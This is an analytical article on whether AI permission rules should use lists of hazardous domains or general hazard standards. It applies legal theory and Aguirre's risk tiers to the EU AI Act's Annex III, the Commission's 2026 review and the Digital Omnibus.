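# Lists of hazardous domains and general hazard standards in AI permission rules

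## The drafting choice and the theory of rules and standards

A permission regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules that determines which AI systems people may build or use freely, which need approval first and which are banned. Some proposals for such a regime include a safe harbour, a provision that exempts narrow AI systems from the stricter duties. A narrow system does a fixed and limited range of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or steering a car, though it may do them better than any person and without human supervision. A few narrow systems could still do enormous damage, so the safe harbour needs an exception, called a carve-out, that puts them back under the stricter duties.

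Wording the carve-out is the hard part. A legislature can list the dangerous domains, as Annex III of the EU AI Act does for high-risk uses. Or it can describe the harm it wants to prevent and leave someone to judge what could cause it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for toxic chemicals. It can also combine a list with a general clause that covers whatever the list omits. Lawyers were arguing over this choice long before anyone proposed to license AI, and three practical questions keep coming up: whether people can predict what the law covers, how long the law takes to reach a new hazard (the regulatory lag), and whether someone can escape it by relabelling or slightly altering a product whose dangerous function stays the same (evasion by reframing).

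### Aguirre's tiers and safe harbours

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes one of the more detailed permission regimes. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. He wants governments to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) but let them build much else. He defines AGI as a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't trained for and learns new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. His example of strong intelligence without generality is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system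 that predicts protein structures. By his thresholds, GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor strong in intelligence.

The duties rise with the number of strong properties. In the table, a "safety case" is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. FLOP are floating-point operations, the usual unit of computing work.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
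|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | "Based on risk and use"; potentially safety cases that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and set specifications such as a kill switch nobody can remove |
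| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in operation | Prohibited unless states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Aguirre uses the term "safe harbour" for a parallel liability scheme. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for the harm their systems do whether or not they were careless. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that it uses little computing power. For most of these, an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case, but credible estimates would be enough for the computing limit. He expects the safe harbours to turn into lighter regulation once regulation is in place, so it is fair to use the term for both.

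The two schemes do not quite match. A narrow system that works unattended at expert level can qualify for the liability safe harbour on narrowness alone, but it is strong in two properties, which puts it in RT-2, where its developer must register before training. A narrow and passive system at expert level is in RT-1. Its developer has no obligations before training, and those before deployment are "based on risk and use". That phrase is a very open general standard, since it does not specify how much risk counts, which uses count or who decides in doubtful cases.

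Aguirre acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where he remarks that an expert virology system, even a narrow and passive one, "should probably go in a higher tier". His cap on computing power would not catch such a system, since by his own figure AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. A dangerous narrow system would therefore fall below the cap and into too low a tier unless the rules made a specific exception for it. The footnote gives only this one example and doesn't propose wording for an exception.

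### Three drafts and three systems

Here are three ways to supply the wording. The texts are illustrations, kept short so that the differences show.

- List: "The safe harbour does not extend to AI systems for biological weapons, for offensive cyber operations or for the control of electricity grids."
- General standard: "The safe harbour does not extend to any AI system that could cause a catastrophe or give a person substantial help in causing one."
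- List with a catch-all clause: "The safe harbour does not extend to AI systems for biological weapons, for offensive cyber operations or for the control of electricity grids, or to any other AI system with a comparable potential for catastrophe."

Suppose three developers want to know whether their AI systems need permission. The first has a protein-design model, which proposes amino-acid sequences that might perform a function a chemist describes. The second has a software-vulnerability finder, which reads and runs a program, looks for flaws an intruder could use, and writes code to prove that each flaw is real. The third has a power-grid controller, which sets the output of generators and switches lines in and out of service, second by second, without waiting for an operator.

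Under Aguirre's tiers, the protein-design model resembles AlphaFold and falls in RT-1. The vulnerability finder and the grid controller, if they perform at expert level, are strong in autonomy and intelligence and fall in RT-2. A developer might try to drop a tier by selling the vulnerability finder without the loop that lets it run unattended, leaving customers to write their own. Aguirre's definition covers this case because it counts a system as autonomous if someone can *easily make* it so. Including what a buyer could do with the product makes it harder to evade the rule by reframing what is sold.

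The list does worse in that respect. Its first two entries depend on a model's purpose, so developers can avoid them by pointing to a legitimate one. The developer of a protein-design model can show from its marketing material that it designed the model for enzymes and vaccines. A vulnerability finder is likewise built for security testing, though it works equally well for an attacker. If the legislature defines the entries by subject matter instead ("biological design", "vulnerability discovery"), developers can no longer evade them this way, but the carve-out then covers every university enzyme laboratory and every bug-hunting tool. The entry on grids clearly covers the grid controller whatever its stated purpose, but it also covers a controller that balances the solar panels and batteries of one college campus, where the worst failure would be a local power cut.

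The general standard gives the right result for both grid controllers, because only the national one could black out a country. Nobody can apply it to the protein-design model without first testing what the model can do and deciding what "substantial help" means, and competent biologists may disagree about both.

Adding the catch-all clause to the list is often an improvement, but the list affects how the clause is interpreted. Courts commonly read general words at the end of a list in light of the items before them, so "any other AI system" comes to mean any other system of the same sort. The protein-design developer can also argue that the legislature considered biology, chose the word "weapons", and so deliberately left medicine out. A catch-all clause covers a hazard more reliably the further that hazard is from anything on the list.

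### Why neither form escapes judgement

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why legal terms do not settle every case. He argued that every general term in a law has a core of cases that it plainly covers and a fringe where competent speakers disagree. He called this open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park bans cars, but whether it bans a toy car or roller skates depends on what one takes the rule to be for. Hart traced the difficulty to two limits on legislators. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not settled what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. The drafter who wrote "offensive cyber operations" with human intruders in mind never decided what to do about a program that proves a flaw by exploiting it on a test machine.

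So a list has borderline cases too. It may have fewer than a general standard, but a list of loosely named domains still leaves much to be decided later.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a different defect, which remains even when the wording is clear. On his account, a rule is a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. Suppose a restaurant wants to spare its guests annoyance and puts up a sign banning dogs. The sign is over-inclusive because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it allows in a shouting drunk. It is a rule because the doorman applies it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If he set it aside in those cases, the restaurant would in effect be using the standard "no annoying guests", and the doorman would decide who was annoying. Similarly, the entry on electricity grids is over-inclusive for the campus controller,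 and the list as a whole is under-inclusive for any dangerous domain it omits.

A general standard states the purpose directly, but it can still cover too much or too little when people apply it. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) explains why by dividing a rule's precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have one accepted meaning among the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match the policy behind it. Diver's example was the American aviation rule that retires airline pilots at sixty. He compared it with a ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" and with a set of tables that disqualify pilots by combinations of factors such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight. The age limit is transparent but grounds many fit pilots. The unreasonable-risk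 test matches the policy on its face, but examiners will apply it in different ways, and its errors appear then. The tables may be both clear and accurate, but they are laborious to use. Diver concluded that making a rule's wording more precise reduces errors of misapplication but increases errors of misspecification.

A drafter of AI rules could do something similar to the tables, replacing "control of electricity grids" with a number of megawatts under control, and "biological weapons" with scores on named laboratory tests. The rule would then not cover the campus controller, and the protein-design developer would know in advance whether it applied to them, once the tests existed and someone had paid to run them. Diver doubted that easier fixes would help much. He argued that adding a list of factors to a vague standard ("taking into consideration" age, health, skill) achieves little as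 long as nobody knows what each factor means or how much it weighs. Allowing exceptions to a precise rule brings back the original question, because someone must decide who deserves an exception. Handling petitions for waiver can then take many of the same resources as applying the vague standard would have.

He also suggested a way to measure these qualities that any regulator could afford. The regulator would give a sample of the people concerned a set of hypothetical cases and ask them to apply the rule. Their agreement with one another measures transparency, their agreement with the rule-maker's intended answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Twenty developers and a one-page description of the protein-design model would be enough for a first look at the three drafts above. Diver thought such measures were expensive proxies, but that seems too severe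 when the alternative is to learn through litigation how well a rule works.

Diver's reasons for preferring one quality over another conflict when applied to a carve-out. He expected transparent rules where people can easily hide an offence, such as overfishing or shipping hazardous chemicals unsafely. Training a small biological model on rented machines is also easy to hide. But he expected flexible or intricate formulas where a wrong classification has serious consequences, and here one could lead to a great many deaths. He also observed that the more people must agree on a text, and the further apart their values, the more they will favour a vague one. This is a reason to view a legislature's use of a phrase like "based on risk and use" with some suspicion. The members may have judged that no better wording exists, or they may simply have been unable to agree on anything else.

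### Kaplow's cost argument

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as one about when to work out what the law requires. It defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when a judge or official applies it to what they did. Either way, someone has to find out which conduct is dangerous. The legislature does this once for a rule, but under a standard each tribunal has to do part of it, as does each person who wants to know whether their conduct is allowed.

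This gives a simple comparison. Write *D* for the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard, *n* for the number of decisions people will make under it, and *s* for the amount a rule saves on each decision. The rule is cheaper when

*D* < *n* × *s*.

In a hypothetical case, a careful list costs $3 million more to prepare than a general standard. A developer who wants to know whether the carve-out covers a system spends $40,000 on lawyers and tests under the standard and $10,000 under the list. The list therefore saves $30,000 per decision and recovers its extra cost after 100 decisions. If 1,000 teams build protein-design models, the list saves $30 million. If only 20 utilities ever consider an autonomous grid controller, it saves $600,000, and the legislature would have done better to use a general standard such as "catastrophe".

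Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards whose content nobody has yet supplied, because people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. He warned against confusing when a law gets its content with how complex it is, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex. Many complaints that rules are over- and under-inclusive compare a crude rule with a subtle standard. It is fairer to compare Diver's tables with his test of unreasonable risk.

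The illustrative list is only partly a rule by Kaplow's definition. Most of the content of its entry on grids is set in advance, but its entry on biological weapons leaves open until later the main question of when a model made for medicine becomes a model for weapons. A legislature that writes an entry like the second does the work of drafting a list, but the result is still in large part a standard.

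### The hazards waiting to be listed

Kaplow's inequality applies to the rule as written and omits the cost of the rule going out of date. Diver noted that a rule-maker can amend a rule that misses its mark, but that amendment is costly and society bears losses in the meantime. For a list, the backlog is easy to estimate. In the long run, the average number of hazards waiting to be listed equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time it takes to list one. This identity is known in queueing theory as Little's law.

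Suppose that a new kind of catastrophic hazard from narrow AI appears once in five years, a rate of 0.2 a year, and that a legislature needs three years to add it to the list. Then

0.2 a year × 3 years = 0.6 hazards waiting, on average.

If new hazards appear at random, the chance that at least one is waiting to be listed on any given day is about 45 per cent. Neither input is a measurement, but the calculation shows that a list can be correct when enacted and diligently maintained, and still have a gap much of the time. Halving the delay helps as much as halving the rate of new hazards, and a legislature can control only the delay. With a delay of six months, the average number of hazards waiting falls to 0.1. This is the case for an amendable annex, a list that officials can change by a quicker procedure than amending the law itself.

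A catch-all clause removes only part of the same delay. Listing a hazard takes time because someone must first notice it and then get the text changed. A general clause legally covers a new hazard from the start, but nobody will invoke the clause until someone has recognised the danger. If recognition takes one of the three years, the catch-all at best lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.2.

Comparing this with the drafting costs requires a dollar figure for each waiting hazard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each one has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. A list with a three-year delay then has an expected loss of $6 million a year, so each year's loss is twice the total extra cost of drafting the list. The catch-all clause would save $4 million of that annual loss, minus whatever its vagueness costs harmless developers who cannot be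 sure they are harmless. With harm on this scale, even slightly better coverage is worth more than a large saving in legal fees. The expected losses change in proportion to the assumed probability, so a reader who doubts the one-in-a-thousand figure can substitute another.

### Rare conduct and irreversible harm

A well-known corollary of Kaplow's inequality is that a standard is better than a rule when the conduct is rare, because *n* is small and a rule therefore saves little. A legislature has little reason to spend years working out the details of a case that may never arise. The rarity of catastrophes is a weaker argument for a general standard of catastrophic potential than it seems, for two reasons.

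The *n* in the inequality is the number of decisions people make under the law, not the number of disasters. Even if engineered pandemics are rare, many teams may build protein-design models, and each has to decide whether the carve-out applies. Kaplow's own reasoning therefore favours a rule for this type of hazard. It favours a standard for the grid controller, where there are few developers.

The other concerns time. Waiting for a case to arise makes sense when a late answer is still useful. After a road accident, a court decides what reasonable care required, the careless driver pays, and other drivers learn from the judgment. If the case that settles what the standard requires is an epidemic, the judgment comes too late for the people it was supposed to protect. The threat of damages can't provide enough deterrence beforehand either, because no developer can pay more than it owns. Aguirre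 takes much the same view of AGI. He favours liability as a stopgap because legislatures can clarify it quickly, without detailed standards, and he would also let judges halt dangerous work. But he concludes that liability is not ultimately the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk, and that regulators must act before the event.

Irreversible harm is therefore a strong objection to waiting until after the harm to decide what a standard requires, but not to standards in general. Hart had already distinguished between a legislature that leaves people to judge for themselves what "due care" demands, with courts correcting them later, and one that has an official body specify what a general standard requires before anyone acts. A regulator who decides, before deployment, whether a particular protein-design model could give substantial help in causing a catastrophe is applying a general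 standard, but the decision then works like a rule for that model's developer.

Diver found that standards for issuing licences tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, and he thought this sensible. A licensing standard mainly guides an official who has to predict future conduct, and it deals with large, complex matters that a simple formula is likely to get wrong. He made an exception for licences that agencies issue in bulk, such as drivers' licences. Each of those decisions matters little, and there are so many of them that clear criteria are worth using despite the errors they cause. Licensing a national grid controller looks like a large and complex matter, but licensing campus controllers would be more like licensing drivers if there were thousands of them.

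A regulator who applies a standard before any harm occurs has more cases to review than a court that applies it afterwards. The court looks only at the cases that went wrong, but the regulator must look at every doubtful system, including the many that would never have hurt anyone, and this delays the useful ones. The regulator must also guess from test results and opinion whether a system will cause harm, while a court already knows, for example, that the grid failed.

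A safe harbour exists so that most developers need not ask permission, which leaves each developer to decide whether it has to ask. If the only test is whether a system "could cause a catastrophe", developers apply that standard alone and have a strong interest in answering no. A protein-design team that sincerely believes its model is harmless never files, and the regulator never learns that there was anything to judge. Review before deployment therefore needs a trigger that developers can apply to themselves with little effort. A list of domains or technical features is much better for this purpose than a general standard, even though it is over-inclusive. Developers can use the list to determine whether they must file, and the regulator can then apply the general standard to decide which systems to approve.

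The timing of the review also matters. Under Aguirre's RT-1, the developer has no obligations until deployment, when the model already exists and someone could steal or leak it. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance of their security. Review before deployment is early enough for the grid controller, because a stolen copy would not control the grid, but it may be too late for the protein-design model.

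The model in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) bears on late review. In it, firms know their own compliance costs and the regulator does not. A regulator who sets a standard after firms have made their first moves can learn from those moves and set a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong must then pay to adjust, so standards work best where adjustment is cheap, and retraining an AI model seldom is. Large firms in the model also choose their first moves to influence the standard, which they cannot do with a rule. The paper's applications come from financial regulation, but the same worry applies in any area of AI where two or three companies dominate and whatever they already do can pass for reasonable.

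### Principles for frontier AI

The fullest application of this debate to AI is *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which considers the related question of how regulators should word the safety duties of companies that build frontier AI. Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Regulators can also choose wording between the two, and the best choice can vary by duty and change over time.

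For now, Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers mainly require developers to follow high-level principles, with rules for some duties where rules are already possible. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Over time, they think the regime should probably become more rule-based.

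They base this advice on several assumptions, and add that anyone who rejects them might do better with more rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty and are best placed to improve those practices, but have incentives that do not match the public interest. Regulators, in their view, lack expertise and information, and find it easier to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.

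Several of these hold less well for a carve-out from a safe harbour for narrow systems, and the last is the weakest. A frontier company has lawyers to handle legal uncertainty, but the builder of a protein-design model may be a professor with four students, who will either ignore a vague clause or abandon the project. Regulators' expertise also varies by domain. Engineers have studied blackouts for generations, and a grid authority has a fair idea of what a bad controller could do to the grid. The assumption that risks are poorly understood looks much sounder for machine-designed proteins. That difference alone would justify a precise entry for grids and a more open one for biology in the same carve-out.

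A vague duty can also be easier to clarify than a vague boundary on which systems the rules cover. A company that knows it is under supervision can ask its supervisor what "safe and secure" requires, and the two can work it out over years, which is how Schuett and colleagues expect principles to become rules. A developer who cannot tell whether the carve-out applies may have no supervisor to ask. The case for principles is therefore strong for systems already under the regime, but it only partly applies to the clause that decides which systems are covered.

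## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, uses lists to identify the AI systems that need regulating and leaves most others alone. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The Act also sets strict duties for systems it classes as high-risk, disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers can build and sell any other system without asking permission. This is close to a safe harbour with a carve-out, but the legislators were concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in general, and most of the harms behind their list are far smaller than a catastrophe.

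A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose use is listed in Annex III, which is the list this section covers.

### From area to use

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), Annex III lists eight areas and specific uses within each. The list of uses is exhaustive, so a system can operate in one of the areas and still not be high-risk.

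| Area in Annex III | Number of listed uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | 3 | Recognising people's emotions |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in the supply of electricity |
| 3. Education and vocational training | 4 | Deciding university admissions |
| 4. Employment | 2 | Selecting job applicants |
| 5. Essential private and public services | 4 | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
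| 6. Law enforcement | 5 | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Helping officials examine visa applications |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Influencing the outcome of an election |

Whether a system has a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. Under the Act, a provider is broadly the person or company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation are evidence of the intended purpose. If that purpose includes no listed use, the system is not high-risk under Annex III, even if a buyer could use it for one. The provider has to determine whether the system has a listed use before it goes on sale.

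Two systems that do the same thing can be classified differently. In one of the Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses a system to detect money laundering, as the law requires. The system is outside the law-enforcement area because the firm is acting on its own behalf. It could have fallen inside that area if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

The Commission has tried to close obvious loopholes. A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a person who approves each output, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. If a provider splits a system into modules that look harmless individually, the Commission treats them as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision in a listed use. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together. Under Article 25, a buyer who gives an existing system a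 new, listed purpose becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

All of these precautions depend on a system eventually being put to a listed use. None of the annex's 25 uses involves designing proteins or finding software flaws. The list therefore does not cover the protein-design model or the vulnerability finder, and their developers have no need to disguise them.

### The exemption that providers give themselves

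For systems inside the list, a listed use creates something like a rebuttable presumption, a starting assumption that the provider can disprove. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
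- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The thought behind all four is that such a system does not materially influence anyone's decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

The Commission's examples show that small differences in what a system does can decide whether it is exempt. A system that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can be exempt. If it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it loses the exemption because it evaluates their content. A system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions might qualify, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

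The provider decides alone whether its system qualifies for the exception. The exception is also a list, since the Commission says that the four conditions are the entire test and that nobody separately assesses how risky the system is. The provider must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system as high-risk.

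In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus kept the requirement to register exempted systems but reduced the information that providers must enter. In the regulation, the legislators still describe registration as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

However, the register has a large gap as a check on evasion. It includes providers who admit to a listed use and then claim an exemption, but a provider who describes a system's purpose so that no listed use applies has nothing to register. Regulators can count the exemptions, but they have no comparable way to count the systems whose providers avoided the list this way.

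### The power to amend the annex

Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses in Annex III without new legislation, by adopting a delegated act under a power the legislature has given it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as uses already on the list. In judging the risk, the Commission considers factors such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes and the extent of the harm.

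A catastrophic hazard would easily meet the condition about risk. For example, a model that could help someone design a pathogen is at least as dangerous as one that grades exams badly. But it would not meet the condition about areas, because biological design belongs to none of the eight. Only the legislature can add an area. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the areas by 2 August 2028, but if the Commission found a gap, it could only propose legislation.

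This restriction has a constitutional reason. The EU treaties allow the legislature to delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law. Deciding which parts of life count as high-risk is arguably among the most essential choices in the Act, while the exact uses within each part are details. The restriction follows that distinction, but it limits the quick procedure to hazards that resemble those the legislators already considered.

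### The first annual review

Article 112 also requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the uses in Annex III and the bans in Article 5 need changing. The Commission published its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force.

The Commission used three kinds of evidence. It questioned the Member States through subgroups of the AI Board, a committee of national representatives. It ran a public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, which received 547 responses, 409 from organisations and 138 from individuals. It also analysed databases of AI incidents, mainly the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses AI to collect reports of harm from public sources, mostly the news.

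Many Member States saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They thought it too early to judge because the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. In the consultation, around 20 per cent of respondents proposed adding uses or areas, or broadening existing uses. The Commission took the rest to be satisfied with the list, but some of them had not commented on the question, so their share is a poor measure of support.

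The incident search covered the period from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025 and produced 3,791 incidents. The Commission sorted them as follows:

- Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright.
- About 10 per cent concerned products under Annex I, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- Some concerned the disclosure duties, for instance deepfakes without a watermark, and others were hypothetical risks that had not yet harmed anyone. The Commission gives no percentage for either.
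- Around 30 per cent deserved closer study. Roughly two-thirds of these related to the bans in Article 5 and one-third to the areas in Annex III.

By these proportions, about 380 incidents, a tenth of the total, fell within the areas in Annex III. The Commission found that a substantial portion of these were probably within listed uses, but that a "considerable number" were not clearly within any. Many of the unclear cases were political disinformation campaigns, which fall under the area of democratic processes. Because that area was already listed, the Commission could have used the quick procedure. It decided instead to clarify the position in its guidelines and continue monitoring.

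The Commission did the same with everything else it flagged under Annex III, and proposed no amendment. Its reasons were that the high-risk duties did not yet apply, that its own guidelines on classification were unfinished and that practical experience was lacking. This is defensible for such a new law, but the Commission's method is harder to defend for rare and severe harms. It set hypothetical risks aside and looked for damage that had happened or had been reasonably likely to happen. A regulator can count cases of wrongful benefit investigations, but it would have no cases to count for a protein-design model that could help to start an epidemic until someone used it that way. The most recent incidents were also almost a year old when the report appeared.

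The Commission applied the same demand for evidence to a Member State's proposal to list AI that helps public authorities grant licences for firearms, explosives or the handling of chemicals. It rejected the proposal, saying there was scant evidence to justify a high-risk classification.

### Therapy chatbots and malware

One Member State asked whether chatbots that offer mental health support should be high-risk when their makers present them as wellbeing tools, and several respondents to the consultation raised the same worry. Classification depends heavily on how the maker describes the chatbot. One marketed for specific mental health conditions is likely to be a medical device and subject to strict controls, while one marketed for general wellbeing probably isn't, even though a depressed user may have much the same conversation with either.

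The European Commission acknowledged that most self-help chatbots outside the medical rules fit no listed use. It noted that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may cover the worst of them, that those that recognise emotions are already high-risk, and that users must be told they are talking to a machine. The Commission put the chatbots under close monitoring, and it might not have been able to add them to the annex anyway, because none of the eight headings covers health care as such. The review thus left in place an instance of evasion by reframing, or at least an opportunity for it.

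A Member State also suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission considered that existing EU law covered the risks adequately, citing the Cyber Solidarity Act and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, and flagged the matter for monitoring. The directive makes it a crime to produce or sell attack software, but only if the maker intends someone to commit an offence with it. The proposed ban also depended on the system's intended purpose, so neither would cover a vulnerability-finding tool sold to security teams.

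### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission identified only one potential regulatory gap, which concerned AI systems that turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images, including images of children. It considered whether Article 5's existing bans on systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities could apply. It concluded that they could not, even though the harm was severe and familiar, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

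Only the legislature can extend Article 5, because it has no equivalent of Article 7. The ban became part of the Omnibus, a bill meant mainly to simplify the Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the dates of Parliament's two votes, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* gives the date of the political agreement.

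| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Start of the period in which the Commission searched for incidents |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans begin to apply |
| 18 July 2025 | The consultation closes, after several respondents have raised sexual deepfakes |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts amendments to the proposal |
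| 7 May 2026 | Political agreement on the Omnibus |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's first annual review notes the gap |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament and then the Council approve the final text |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the regulation |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The regulatory lag is 28 months if measured from the Act's entry into force to the day the ban applies, and 35 months if measured from the start of the incident search. The hazard is older than the Act. DeepNude, an application that produced fake nude pictures of women, appeared in June 2019, about seven and a half years before the ban. The ban applies just over a year after the Omnibus was proposed, but conditions were favourable: a suitable bill was already before the legislature, the victims were visible, and few people were prepared to defend the product.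 A ban on some kinds of biological model would face organised and respectable opponents.

The annual review did little to speed up the process, since it appeared 13 days after the political agreement. The Commission had gathered much of the evidence a year earlier, and the legislators could act before the review was finished.

They also changed how the list works. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, now lists nine banned practices, and the ninth does not depend wholly on a system's intended purpose. According to the European Parliament and Council's preamble to the Omnibus, providers may not market a system intended to generate such material. They also may not market one for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban just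 by advertising the product for fashion photography.

This gives the provider less certainty, because it must judge which misuse it should have foreseen and whether its safeguards match the state of the art. The legislators reduced the uncertainty by excluding cartoonish depictions and images made with the person's explicit consent. The word "reproducible" also reduces it, because a provider can test before release whether users can obtain the forbidden output repeatedly. A drafter could write a similar entry for a protein-design model or a vulnerability finder, but the forbidden output would be harder to define, since a legitimate customer may have paid for a working exploit.

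### The grid controller under point 2

Point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure, covers AI "intended to be used as safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Several respondents to the consultation wanted it to include other systems on which the reliability and continuity of infrastructure depend. The Commission again chose to monitor the issue.

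The national grid controller from the earlier example is clearly in the right area, but it is harder to tell whether it is a safety component. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The Omnibus added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The European Parliament and Council thought the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They explain that a system whose only functions are, for example, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function.

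A vendor could therefore sell the controller as an optimiser that lowers the cost of electricity, and leave overload protection to separate equipment. Described that way, the controller has no safety function. It should still qualify under the part of the definition that covers dangerous failures, because a malfunction could cut power to hospitals across a country. That part concerns consequences, so the vendor cannot change the result by describing the controller differently. In effect, the legislators included a small general hazard standard in an entry on the list.

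Recital 55 in the preamble to the original Act describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A controller that sets the output of every generator is necessary for the grid to function, so the recital, read literally, would leave it out while making the fire-alarm controls high-risk. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the definition in the articles ought to prevail. Even so, the controller is the most dangerous system in this area and its classification is the most doubtful.

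The campus controller is easier to classify. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive, which covers assets and networks necessary for an essential service. One college's solar panels and batteries probably don't meet that definition. The definition excludes small systems roughly as a threshold in megawatts would, but it is less precise for borderline cases.

If the national controller is high-risk, the exemption in Article 6(3) does not help its vendor, since a system that switches lines by itself does more than prepare someone else's decision. Adding an operator who confirms each command would make no difference under the Act, though it might under Aguirre's tiers. The vendor would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It would assess its own compliance, since only biometric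 systems in Annex III can involve outside assessment bodies. Aguirre's plan would require a safety case approved by the authorities.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for systems in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the text on EUR-Lex, the legislators attribute the delay to technical standards and national enforcement authorities not being ready on time. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates instead.

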